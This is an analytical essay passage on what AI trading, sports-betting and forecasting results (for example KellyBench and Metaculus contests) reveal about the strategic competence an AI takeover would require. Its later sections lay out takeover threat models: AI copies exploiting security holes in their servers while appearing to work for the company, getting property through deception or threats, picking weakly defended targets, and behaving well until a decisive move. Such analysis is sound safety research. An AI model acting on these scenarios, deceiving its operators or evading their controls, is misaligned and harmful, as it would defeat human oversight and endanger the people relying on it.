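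Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half of its money. Profit was difficult for anyone because the system charged a 2.3% fee on every trade, so trading a whole account 20 times would have used up 37% of it. Owners together still withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they deposited, so the larger accounts presumably lost a much smaller share than the median one.

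The second system began in June 2026 and traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price without an expiry date and allow heavy borrowing. About 100 agents were active at a time. Most traded at live prices in simulated accounts of $10,000, although a few users traded real money. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange.

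That nine-point gap is uncertain because the agents completed only 353 trades in those four days, and trades on the same day tend to win or lose together. Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this correlation makes margins of error in their data about 2.5 times too small. With that correction, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. The people in the sample also came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than typical retail traders. The agents' losses over a longer period are more convincing. By late July they had lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

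The agents did not adjust their borrowing for volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups, from the calmest markets to the most volatile. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although an hour's ordinary price movement on a typical $5,000 position was worth about $15 in the calmest markets and $88 in the most volatile. The exchange forces a position to close when its losses use up too much of the money behind it. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

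Leverage depended mostly on the owner's risk setting, so the owners and the software share the blame. But in 45% of their trades, the agents stated how far the price could move before the position would be closed by force, and still took positions of the same size as in their other trades. Those positions were closed by force more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 1.2% for the others.

The software's display also shaped the agents' choices. The agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. A rival who knew this could try to push an asset into third place and then sell it to the agents. Barton and colleagues don't report that anyone did, but the Norwegian day traders exploited a similarly predictable program.

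Better memory didn't reliably help the agents revise their plans. Those that wrote to their memory more often tended to lose more, although losing agents may have had more to write about. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions following instructions that its owner had deleted, and it still cited those instructions three weeks later.

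## Machine results in betting and forecasting contests

Language-model agents have shown little or no alpha in stock and cryptocurrency markets. The agents may be poor strategists, or markets may be unusually hard to beat. Sports betting and forecasting contests can help separate these explanations because they also require judgement under uncertainty but have different standards for success.

### How much to bet

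A bettor has to decide how much to stake as well as what to bet on. In 1956 John Kelly worked out the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either wins or loses, the Kelly rule is

share of money to stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each £1 staked if the bet wins. If r is 1 and p is 52%, the bettor should stake 4%. A bettor who starts with £1,000 and wins 52 of 100 such bets ends up with about £1,083.

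Suppose the bettor wrongly believes that p is 60%. The rule then gives a stake of 20%, and the same 52 wins leave about £292. The bettor had a real edge but lost 71% of the money by betting too much. Bill Benter, who used a computer system to bet on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of what the rule recommended to allow for such errors. A quarter of the mistaken stake, or 5%, would have left the bettor with £1,078.

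### A simulated football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model received past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds. On each of 120 matchdays, it could revise its forecasting program, place bets and then see the results. Each model went through the season five times, with its starting money scaled to £100,000.

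| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny. A model that bet a penny each time would have lost less than 1% of its money, which is better than the average result of all five models.

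Making a profit was hard because the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. If a team has a 50% chance of winning, a fair bet returns £2 for each £1 staked, but these odds would return about £1.90, so a bettor would need to win about 53% of such bets to break even. Another problem was that, on the bets they chose, all five models' probabilities were less accurate than the odds.

The models often failed to carry out their own plans. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for the Kelly rule but never managed to use it, and in one run it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In eight runs, a model declared the season over while matches were still going on.

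The models also handled unfamiliar conditions badly. Luton Town had just been promoted to the Premier League, and the data contained none of the club's matches there. In one run, GLM-5 identified its forecasts for Luton as unreliable and stopped betting on the club, but kept betting on the other two newly promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified an apparent edge as implausible but bet on it anyway because its forecasting program had calculated it.

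Runs in which the models kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs without any updates. The stronger models updated more, so part of this difference may come from their other abilities. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out from its results that it had no edge and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. This is one of the clearest cases of a language model abandoning a losing strategy, although the model didn't find a profitable replacement.

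A bettor with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the same task and made 5.1%. The bettor tested about 260 possible predictors, kept fewer than 10, and placed only 39 bets. The bettor's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so the profit is weak evidence of an edge. Experts in quantitative betting also wrote a scoring guide for the strategies, on which the bettor scored 73.1% and the best model scored 26.5%.

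When Grady and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the scoring guide, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. Three runs are very little evidence, but they suggest that the model could carry out a better strategy than it had produced without the guide. Giving it more than 30 research papers on betting and forecasting didn't help.

These results date from April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since, so the losses are a poor guide to what the best models could do in December. The models' training data probably also included information about the season. GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0. The instructions told models to bet by fixed rules and not from memory, and the models seem to have complied, since better use of their memories should have made them money.

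### The 2026 World Cup

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. They could not have memorized the results, because every match took place after their training had ended. Before each match, they searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of $100.

None of the four forecast as accurately as the betting market. Their returns ranged from −18% to +10%, and betting the same amount on the favourite in every match earned more than any of them. All four lost money on the bets that went against the market.

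The returns are weak evidence of which model is the best bettor. With 104 bets at roughly even odds, luck typically moves the total return by about 10 percentage points. The favourites' success was probably luck too, because always backing the favourite should lose money in the long run due to the bookmaker's margin.

All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so most of the difference in their returns came from how they bet. One model labeled 36% of its wrong picks as errors, while another labeled 86% of its wrong picks that way. Neither rate is obviously right, since a team correctly given a 60% chance of winning will still fail to win 40% of the time.

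### Forecasting contests

Machines have done much better in contests where entrants only submit probabilities. Metaculus is a website where people and programs forecast outcomes such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the site's Metaculus Cup, the news agency AFP reported in October.

Bots improved quickly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 cup. Only 51 entrants had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, so the bot did worse than most people who took a full part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings are public.

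Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots answered 297 questions in spring 2026, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

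The summer result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data fit anything from a 6-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The earlier 20-point lead has clearly disappeared, although individual professionals still took the top four places, ahead of every bot.

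The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar tie between AI systems and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving and answered later questions, so the two groups never competed on the same questions at the same time.

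The forecasting contests test only part of strategic competence. Tesla's deliveries don't depend on what a bot predicts, and a forecaster doesn't have to plan for opponents. The betting tests have the same limitation, since the simulated season used historical odds that didn't react to the models' bets. Opponents learning the models' methods therefore can't explain poor results in those tests.

### Why a good forecaster may not beat the price

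A market price pools many people's forecasts. Suppose 25 forecasters each estimate the chance of an event, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 2 points. A machine with a typical error of 5 points would win a contest against them individually but lose money betting against their average.

Real forecasters read the same news, so their errors overlap and pooling their forecasts helps less. Adding weak forecasters can make the average worse. In Wilson's summer figures, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best bots did.

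ForecastBench gives direct evidence on how models use market prices. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's own test models with and without this probability, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without the market's probability and 68.1 with it. Copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse.

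Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, while none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus says it compared the forecasts with the price that forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and makes the test harsher than described. Even against the older price, three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying that price.

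An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the market. Each did better than the newer price by a margin that would be significant in a single test. Dominus argues that these two don't need the usual correction for multiple tests because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by ranking above the superforecasters on the same kind of questions. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. Either may have a small edge over the market, but it would take more questions to tell.

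Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises AI forecasters for relying on market prices. It argues that an AI anchored to the market will follow it even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how human and AI forecasters compare. Staying close to the price is often sensible if the only goal is accuracy, but a bettor can profit only when a forecast differs from the price. A forecaster who always agrees with an excellent market could therefore place very high in a contest without ever finding a bet worth making.

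A forecaster whose estimate is more accurate than the market price may still not make money. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 62%. Buying it earns an average of 2 cents before trading costs, so trading costs of 3 cents lead to an average loss of 1 cent. In a forecasting contest, answering 62% instead of 60% would raise the forecaster's expected score. Bettors can also lose heavily by staking too much, even when their bets are profitable on average.

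EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the pooled forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. There is also room for skill where prices are right on average. If 60 of 100 contracts priced at 60 cents pay out, a trader who can tell some of the 60 from the other 40 could still make money.

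Some of the remaining uncertainty may be impossible for any forecaster to remove. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether there are limits that neither human nor machine forecasters can pass. If the best forecasters are near such a limit, even a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly more accurate, and its forecasting scores would be weak evidence of its other abilities.

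### AI traders in prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts on events for real money. Making money there would seem to be a harder test for an AI system than a forecasting contest, because the system has to trade against the market price.

But such a profit may not come from better forecasts. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 46 cents on Kalshi, and a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 50 cents on Polymarket. A program that buys both pays 96 cents and receives $1 whatever happens, provided the two markets settle the question the same way. The 4-cent profit, before fees, comes from arbitrage. The program has to find the price gap before its rivals do, but it doesn't have to forecast the event.

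A forecasting program might buy only the Kalshi contract, at 46 cents, because it puts the chance of the event at 55%. It expects to make 9 cents, but it loses all 46 if the event doesn't happen. Total profit doesn't distinguish this kind of trade from arbitrage, but a record of every trade, with its time and price, would. An arbitrage program would usually hold positions that cancel out, whereas a good forecasting program would hold one-sided positions and make money on them over many unrelated events.

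## Whether market results measure the strategic competence an AI takeover would need

Suppose a program traded in prediction markets for years and made money on one-sided positions in many unrelated events. It would clearly be a good forecaster, but it might still be unable to outplan a government that was trying to shut it down. People who doubt that AI could take over the world might nonetheless argue from the trading record like this:

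1. To take control of the world against human resistance, an AI would need much more strategic competence than people have.
2. Successful trading requires the same competence.
3. A machine with that much competence would therefore beat the market by a wide margin, and keep doing so.
4. No machine has done this.

It would follow that no existing machine has enough strategic competence to take over.

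The claim that no machine has beaten the market by a wide margin is false if organisations that use machines count. The Medallion fund has done it for decades, though with a large research staff. The claim is roughly true of machines that plan unaided, since language-model agents, which come closer to that than Medallion's trading systems do, have shown no reliable alpha.

Whether future machines will do better in markets depends on why today's machines fall short. If they lack ability, later models may be more capable. If markets limit what any trader can earn, later models will face the same limit, but it may not apply outside markets.

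In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that a takeover would not require superhuman competence. He supposes that a company trains the first AI system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies of the system for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked together against humanity, their numbers could make up for their lack of superhuman ability.

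*Some Thoughts on "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined"* objects that Karnofsky's argument assumes the copies can coordinate smoothly. Karnofsky makes this assumption openly in order to ask what would happen next. The trading record offers little support for it. When 1,544 agents running the same model bought the same cryptocurrency token within an hour, they were acting alike, which is different from dividing up a task or keeping a secret together.

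Karnofsky also names quantitative trading as one way for AI systems to raise money, and the market evidence applies directly to this. If there were 300 million copies of an AI, they couldn't all earn $500,000 a year, about what quantitative funds pay a new machine-learning PhD, because they would be competing for the same mispricings. At that rate, they would make $150 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces. But Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AIs. Medallion's profits, which averaged about $7 billion a year from 2010 to 2018, would pay for a lot of property.

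### How the two contests differ

Trading tests the competence a takeover would need only to the extent that the two contests are alike.

| Feature | Trading in a liquid market | Trying to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting opponents | Thousands of well-funded traders at all times | Perhaps few at first, but many once people notice |
| Noise | Luck can hide skill for years | Varies, but some steps clearly work or fail |
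| Repeated decisions | Up to millions a year | Perhaps a few dozen important ones |
| Length of plans | Mostly milliseconds to months | Probably months or years |
| Capacity | The trader's own orders use up the profit | Gains may make further gains easier |
| Deception and force | Largely illegal | Available to an AI that ignores the law |
| Persuasion and alliances | Little room, and collusion is often illegal | Important in most scenarios |
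| A single loss | Usually survivable without heavy borrowing | May end the attempt |

Some of these differences make markets the harder contest. Other traders have already corrected most of the obvious pricing mistakes, and each successful trade leaves less profit to make. Outside markets, an AI that acquired servers could use them to run more copies of itself and acquire more servers. Its growth would eventually attract attention, but its success would not automatically reduce its returns.

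The law also prohibits tactics that a takeover attempt could use. Spoofing can deceive sophisticated trading programs, but a firm that relies on it risks prosecution. A machine that was very good at deceiving people and only average at predicting prices would therefore have an unremarkable trading record.

Other differences make markets easier. Medallion's trades reportedly succeed only 50.75% of the time, which is enough to make the fund rich over millions of bets. Such a small edge would be nearly useless for a takeover plan with ten steps that collapses if any of them fails. With a 50.75% chance of success at each step, the plan would work about once in 900 attempts. With a 95% chance, it would work about 60% of the time.

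That calculation assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. In Karnofsky's scenario, most AI systems behave well while they wait for a chance to overpower humanity decisively, and people keep using AI despite scattered incidents. If people overlook early failures, an AI may get several tries at some steps. It would still need to judge correctly when to make its decisive move, whereas a trader who gets the timing wrong can usually try again.

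### Doubts about long-range planning

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI systems will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that AI would have a large advantage at long-range planning. They argue that the further ahead anyone predicts, the less a sophisticated method gains over a simple one. Detailed weather models are very useful for forecasting the next few days, but for a date several months away they do no better than historical averages. Barak and Edelman expect the same to be true of elaborate strategies for companies and countries.

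They also argue that people would have AI tools of their own, so the right comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with only short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage in setting strategy.

Barak and Edelman mention stock picking as an example, though they don't examine trading results. They call picking stocks for next week's return a short-term goal and maximising a company's market value over a decade a long-term one. On their theory, AI should be useful for the weekly task. Profitable fast trading programs are consistent with the theory, but the poor results of language-model traders don't support it.

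Renaissance's Medallion fund replaces its positions quickly and has done far better than the firm's slower Institutional Equities fund. The gap may reflect better models at short horizons, but it could also arise if the models were equally good at every horizon, because a faster fund can make many more separate bets and Renaissance limits Medallion's size.

Barak and Edelman draw evidence from outside markets, using the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers if processing information quickly were the key to leadership.

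One pattern in the same figures fits their theory less well. Chief executives' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest group, and running a large company presumably involves longer plans and more people. A comparison among people also can't show what a mind well outside the human range could do.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, suggests another explanation for the Swedish data. Companies may accept a slightly lower score from a chief executive who has charisma or another quality the job needs. Heninger and Johnson agree that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains where events are hard to predict, but they doubt that the gains fall close to zero, or that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

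In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no amount of skill can remove because the events themselves are partly random. They think trained people are already close to this limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They therefore predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at either task than trained people, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools.

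*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that evidence has already contradicted these predictions or soon will. By the summer of 2026, the best forecasting bots had matched a team of professionals. The tie could mean that both had reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the bots were on their way to surpassing the professionals. Contests over the next year or two should help show which explanation is right.

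Trading isn't one of Narayanan and Kapoor's two examples, and their argument doesn't extend to it if much of the unpredictability in prices comes from competition instead of chance. Even good models explain less than 1% of the variation in monthly stock returns, but part of the reason may be that people look for patterns in markets and respond to what they find, which is why AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive". A trader that saw patterns nobody else could see might still predict prices well, so the poor results of existing forecasters don't show how predictable prices ultimately are.

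Some physical limits on prediction are firmer. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes more than 2 centimetres, roughly the width of a disk. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that quantum uncertainty makes perfect measurement impossible, so no level of intelligence could remove limits of this kind.

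A planner may not need such forecasts, though. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the pinball article argues that the more one can control an outcome, the less one needs to predict it. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, says that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* likewise accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would prevent an AI from outsmarting humanity. It lists hard sudoku puzzles, which computers solve easily, among the problems equivalent to chaotic systems.

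This reply points to an important difference between the two contests. An ordinary trader has little control over prices and has to predict them, and regulators punish traders who try to manipulate them. An AI trying to take over could make the world more predictable, for instance by cutting off an opponent's communications. Unlike a thermostat, though, the AI would have opponents. People who noticed what it was doing would try to regain control, and it would again have to predict what they would do.

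### Room above the human level

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known argument that machines could have abilities far above the human level. It discusses trading programs in its account of the 2010 flash crash, which Grossi's notes on the book, *Superintelligence* (2016), quote. The crash was an accident, so it is not evidence about whether a machine can outplan its rivals. Any argument that infers Bostrom's "strategizing" superpower from fund returns is therefore an extension of his work by other people.

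Bostrom also allows for very uneven abilities. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises the chapter, a system strong in one area could use that strength to develop others. For example, an AI that excelled at AI research might develop social skills it had lacked. If so, a poor result in trading, or in any other single field, would be weak evidence of what the system could do a year later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably be fatal to humanity, writes about markets at length. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict the direction of its errors. The closest everyday example is the price of a heavily traded share. The price may turn out to be far too high, but very few people can reliably say so in advance. Similarly, a superintelligence might get the number of hydrogen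 atoms in a star wrong, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that its answer will be 10% too high, because any reasoning that led a person to that conclusion would also be available to the machine.

In this comparison, the market price stands for the superior mind and the individual trader for humanity. If the comparison is sound, a machine that fails to beat the market could still be far better than any single person, because the market price already is.

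Arbital uses a separate term, instrumental efficiency, for having plans that nobody can improve on, and says that markets are not an example of it because prices estimate values rather than choose between strategies. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million to create a liquid market that would design a nuclear power plant as good as the best one a person could propose. Yudkowsky's own account therefore gives a reason to doubt that successful trading requires the same competence as a takeover, since a trader could be excellent at finding wrong prices but mediocre at designing a plan with many parts.

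In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that the efficiency of prices is relative. An amateur may be unable to fault a chess grandmaster's moves even when they contain mistakes that a computer would exploit. Similarly, prices that almost nobody can beat may still contain errors that a better mind could find. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by predicting the stock market's reaction to COVID lockdowns before others did. That is a single event, and people who made the opposite bet are less likely to talk about it, but it suggests that a better understanding of the world can sometimes pay even in liquid markets.

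A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that a machine could be dangerous before it is better than people in every way. It could cause most of the same problems while still being worse than people at some things, and trading could be one of them.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, and someone writing in 2010 might have said the same of individual superforecasters, but better methods later raised the standard in both cases. The group compares assuming that the current best is the limit to seeing that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can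 go faster.

The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than other fields, such as energy generation. The history it cites doesn't show how much room is left, since improvements can continue right up to a limit. Trading profits don't show this either, because they measure a trader's advantage over its rivals.

### Easier targets than a liquid market

A takeover attempt could also choose targets that are less well defended than share prices. When a large company's shares are slightly too cheap, thousands of professionals have a reason to notice and a simple way to profit. Many other mistakes last because nobody can make money by correcting them. Arbital gives the example of a company that keeps a bad chief executive for years. Many investors may know this is a mistake, and the share price may jump when the board replaces the executive, but most investors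 cannot fire the executive themselves.

Karnofsky names several targets of this kind. AI systems might find security holes in the servers they run on, then use the machines for their own purposes while appearing to work for the company. They might also use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent property for them. Karnofsky believes security holes are common and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. An AI could do all this without outperforming the combined judgement of thousands of well-paid rivals.

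Trading provides some evidence that weak defences matter. Two Norwegian day traders exploited Timber Hill's program for more than four months because few others traded those shares. The price drift after GPT-4 read headlines was also much larger for small companies, whose shares professionals find expensive to trade. A system with no edge in the largest companies' shares may therefore do well against less attentive opponents.

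This reply substantially weakens the inference from failure in markets, but it applies better to the early stages of a takeover than to later ones. The Norwegians made only about $75,000, partly because neglected markets are small. An AI could collect money and servers from careless victims, but it would eventually have to overcome armed forces, security services and AI companies that were trying to stop it and would learn from its earlier attacks. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could greatly expand the use of software formally proved secure, which would remove some of the easy targets.

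A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while the defenders have to rule out all such strategies. This asymmetry helps an attacker who can search in private. But the AI can't learn whether its best idea works without trying at least part of it, and a failed trial may warn the defenders.

Markets also show how some of these defences perform. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring, audits and circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. In the flash crash, a brief automatic pause was enough for prices to begin recovering, but at Knight Capital nobody acted on the early warnings. Neither program was built to evade its controls, so these cases are better evidence about accidents than about a hostile AI.

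### How far one result should move an estimate

The remaining step in the argument is the claim that a sufficiently competent machine would beat the market. The probabilities here are only illustrative and show why that claim matters.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 AI systems have the strategic competence a takeover would need, and that all 1,000 try to beat the market. Suppose also that 80% of the competent systems fail, because prices are hard to beat and luck hides skill, and that 95% of the incompetent ones fail.

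The failures then include 400 competent systems and 475 incompetent ones, so a system that fails still has a 46% chance (400/875) of being competent, only slightly below the initial 50%. The successes include 100 competent systems and 25 incompetent ones, so a system that succeeds has an 80% chance of being competent.

Now suppose only 20% of competent systems fail. The failures then include 100 competent systems and the same 475 incompetent ones, so a failure lowers the estimate from 50% to 17%. Two people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same trading results if one accepts the 80% figure and the other accepts the 20% figure.

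| Competent systems that fail | Incompetent systems that fail | Chance of competence after a failure | Chance of competence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 46% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 17% | 94% |
| 80% | 85% | 48% | 57% |

In the last row, 15% of incompetent systems succeed instead of 5%, so a success raises the estimate only to 57%. These systems could be narrow programs that trade well because of fast connections, good data or accurate estimates of trading costs, but couldn't plan anything else. If 20% of them succeeded, the same as for competent systems, a success wouldn't change the estimate. Many narrow programs have made money in markets, which seriously weakens any argument that profitable machines must be good strategists.

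How often a competent system would fail at trading depends on what "competent" means. Karnofsky's AIs have about the same abilities as skilled people, and most skilled people don't beat the market after costs. These AIs would probably fail at least 80% of the time, so a failure would be weak evidence that a system was below their level. Bostrom's superpowers substantially exceed the abilities of the rest of civilisation combined. In theory, there is a limit to how much any trader can take out of a market, so even a system that strong might not get very rich by trading, but it should at least make some money. A failure rate of 20% or lower seems more reasonable for it. The poor results of today's language-model agents are therefore fairly good evidence that they lack Bostrom's superpowers, but poor evidence about whether many copies of a somewhat better model would be dangerous.

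The length of the test matters too. In Wang's replays, the standard error of one run's alpha over about a year was roughly 7 percentage points. A system with a true alpha of 5% a year, which is more than most fund managers achieve, would have only about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result in such a run. It would need about 16 years of returns to raise that chance to 80%.

Many failures could in principle provide stronger evidence than one. If strategically competent agents fail 80% of the time and other agents fail 95% of the time, ten independent failures would lower the estimated probability of competence from 50% to about 15%. But agents that run on similar models and trade in the same months tend to fail for the same reasons, so ten of their failures provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

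### Tests that would be more informative

A good test would rarely confuse competent systems with narrow ones. One improvement would be to remove the advantage of speed. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016) considers the same remedy as Budish and his colleagues, trading at set times instead of continuously. An experimenter could run such a market and give every participant the same news, computing budget and trading costs, so that a program couldn't win through a faster connection or private data.

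The experimenter could then change the market without warning, for example by replacing half of the opponents or altering how orders affect prices. Staff would not be allowed to help the systems. Each system would trade in two versions, one that could revise its strategy and one that had to keep its strategy from before the change. If the first version then earned 6% and the second lost 4%, revising the strategy would have improved the return by 10 percentage points. Real funds almost never provide this comparison, because their researchers keep changing the models.

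The opponents should also have time to prepare. Between sessions, professional traders could study the system's past orders, write programs to exploit patterns in them, and improve those programs after each loss. If the system kept its lead over many sessions, that would show it could keep up with adapting opponents itself. Outsiders can't infer this from Medallion's returns, because they don't know whether the fund's models or its staff responded to rivals.

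Simulations would help answer questions that market records leave open. Wellman's slides cite a study by Johnson and colleagues that counted 18,520 extremely fast price jumps and crashes in five years and attributed them to interactions between trading programs. Other researchers cited in the slides blamed a special type of order that can bypass the usual rule for finding the best price. Researchers may not be able to tell from prices alone whether programs were reacting to one another, but they can remove the special order from a simulated market and see whether the jumps continue.

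Researchers could turn Barak and Edelman's two imaginary firms into a real experiment by having teams of people with AI tools compete against AI systems working alone. Each side would run a simulated company, with some contests lasting a simulated month and others ten simulated years. If Barak and Edelman are right, the AI systems' advantage should shrink as the contests get longer. The simulation would need rivals, customers and regulators that respond realistically, which would be harder to build than a simulated stock exchange.

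None of these tests covers persuasion, alliances or a loss that ends the game. A test of these could use contests that last several days and let players negotiate, break promises and permanently eliminate one another. One contest would show little, because luck might decide it. But if a system faced a single human team of equal strength in each of 200 separate contests and won 60% of them, its result would be almost three standard errors above an even record. The other players should be new each time and should know how the system behaved in earlier contests, since a reputation for breaking promises would make allies harder to find.
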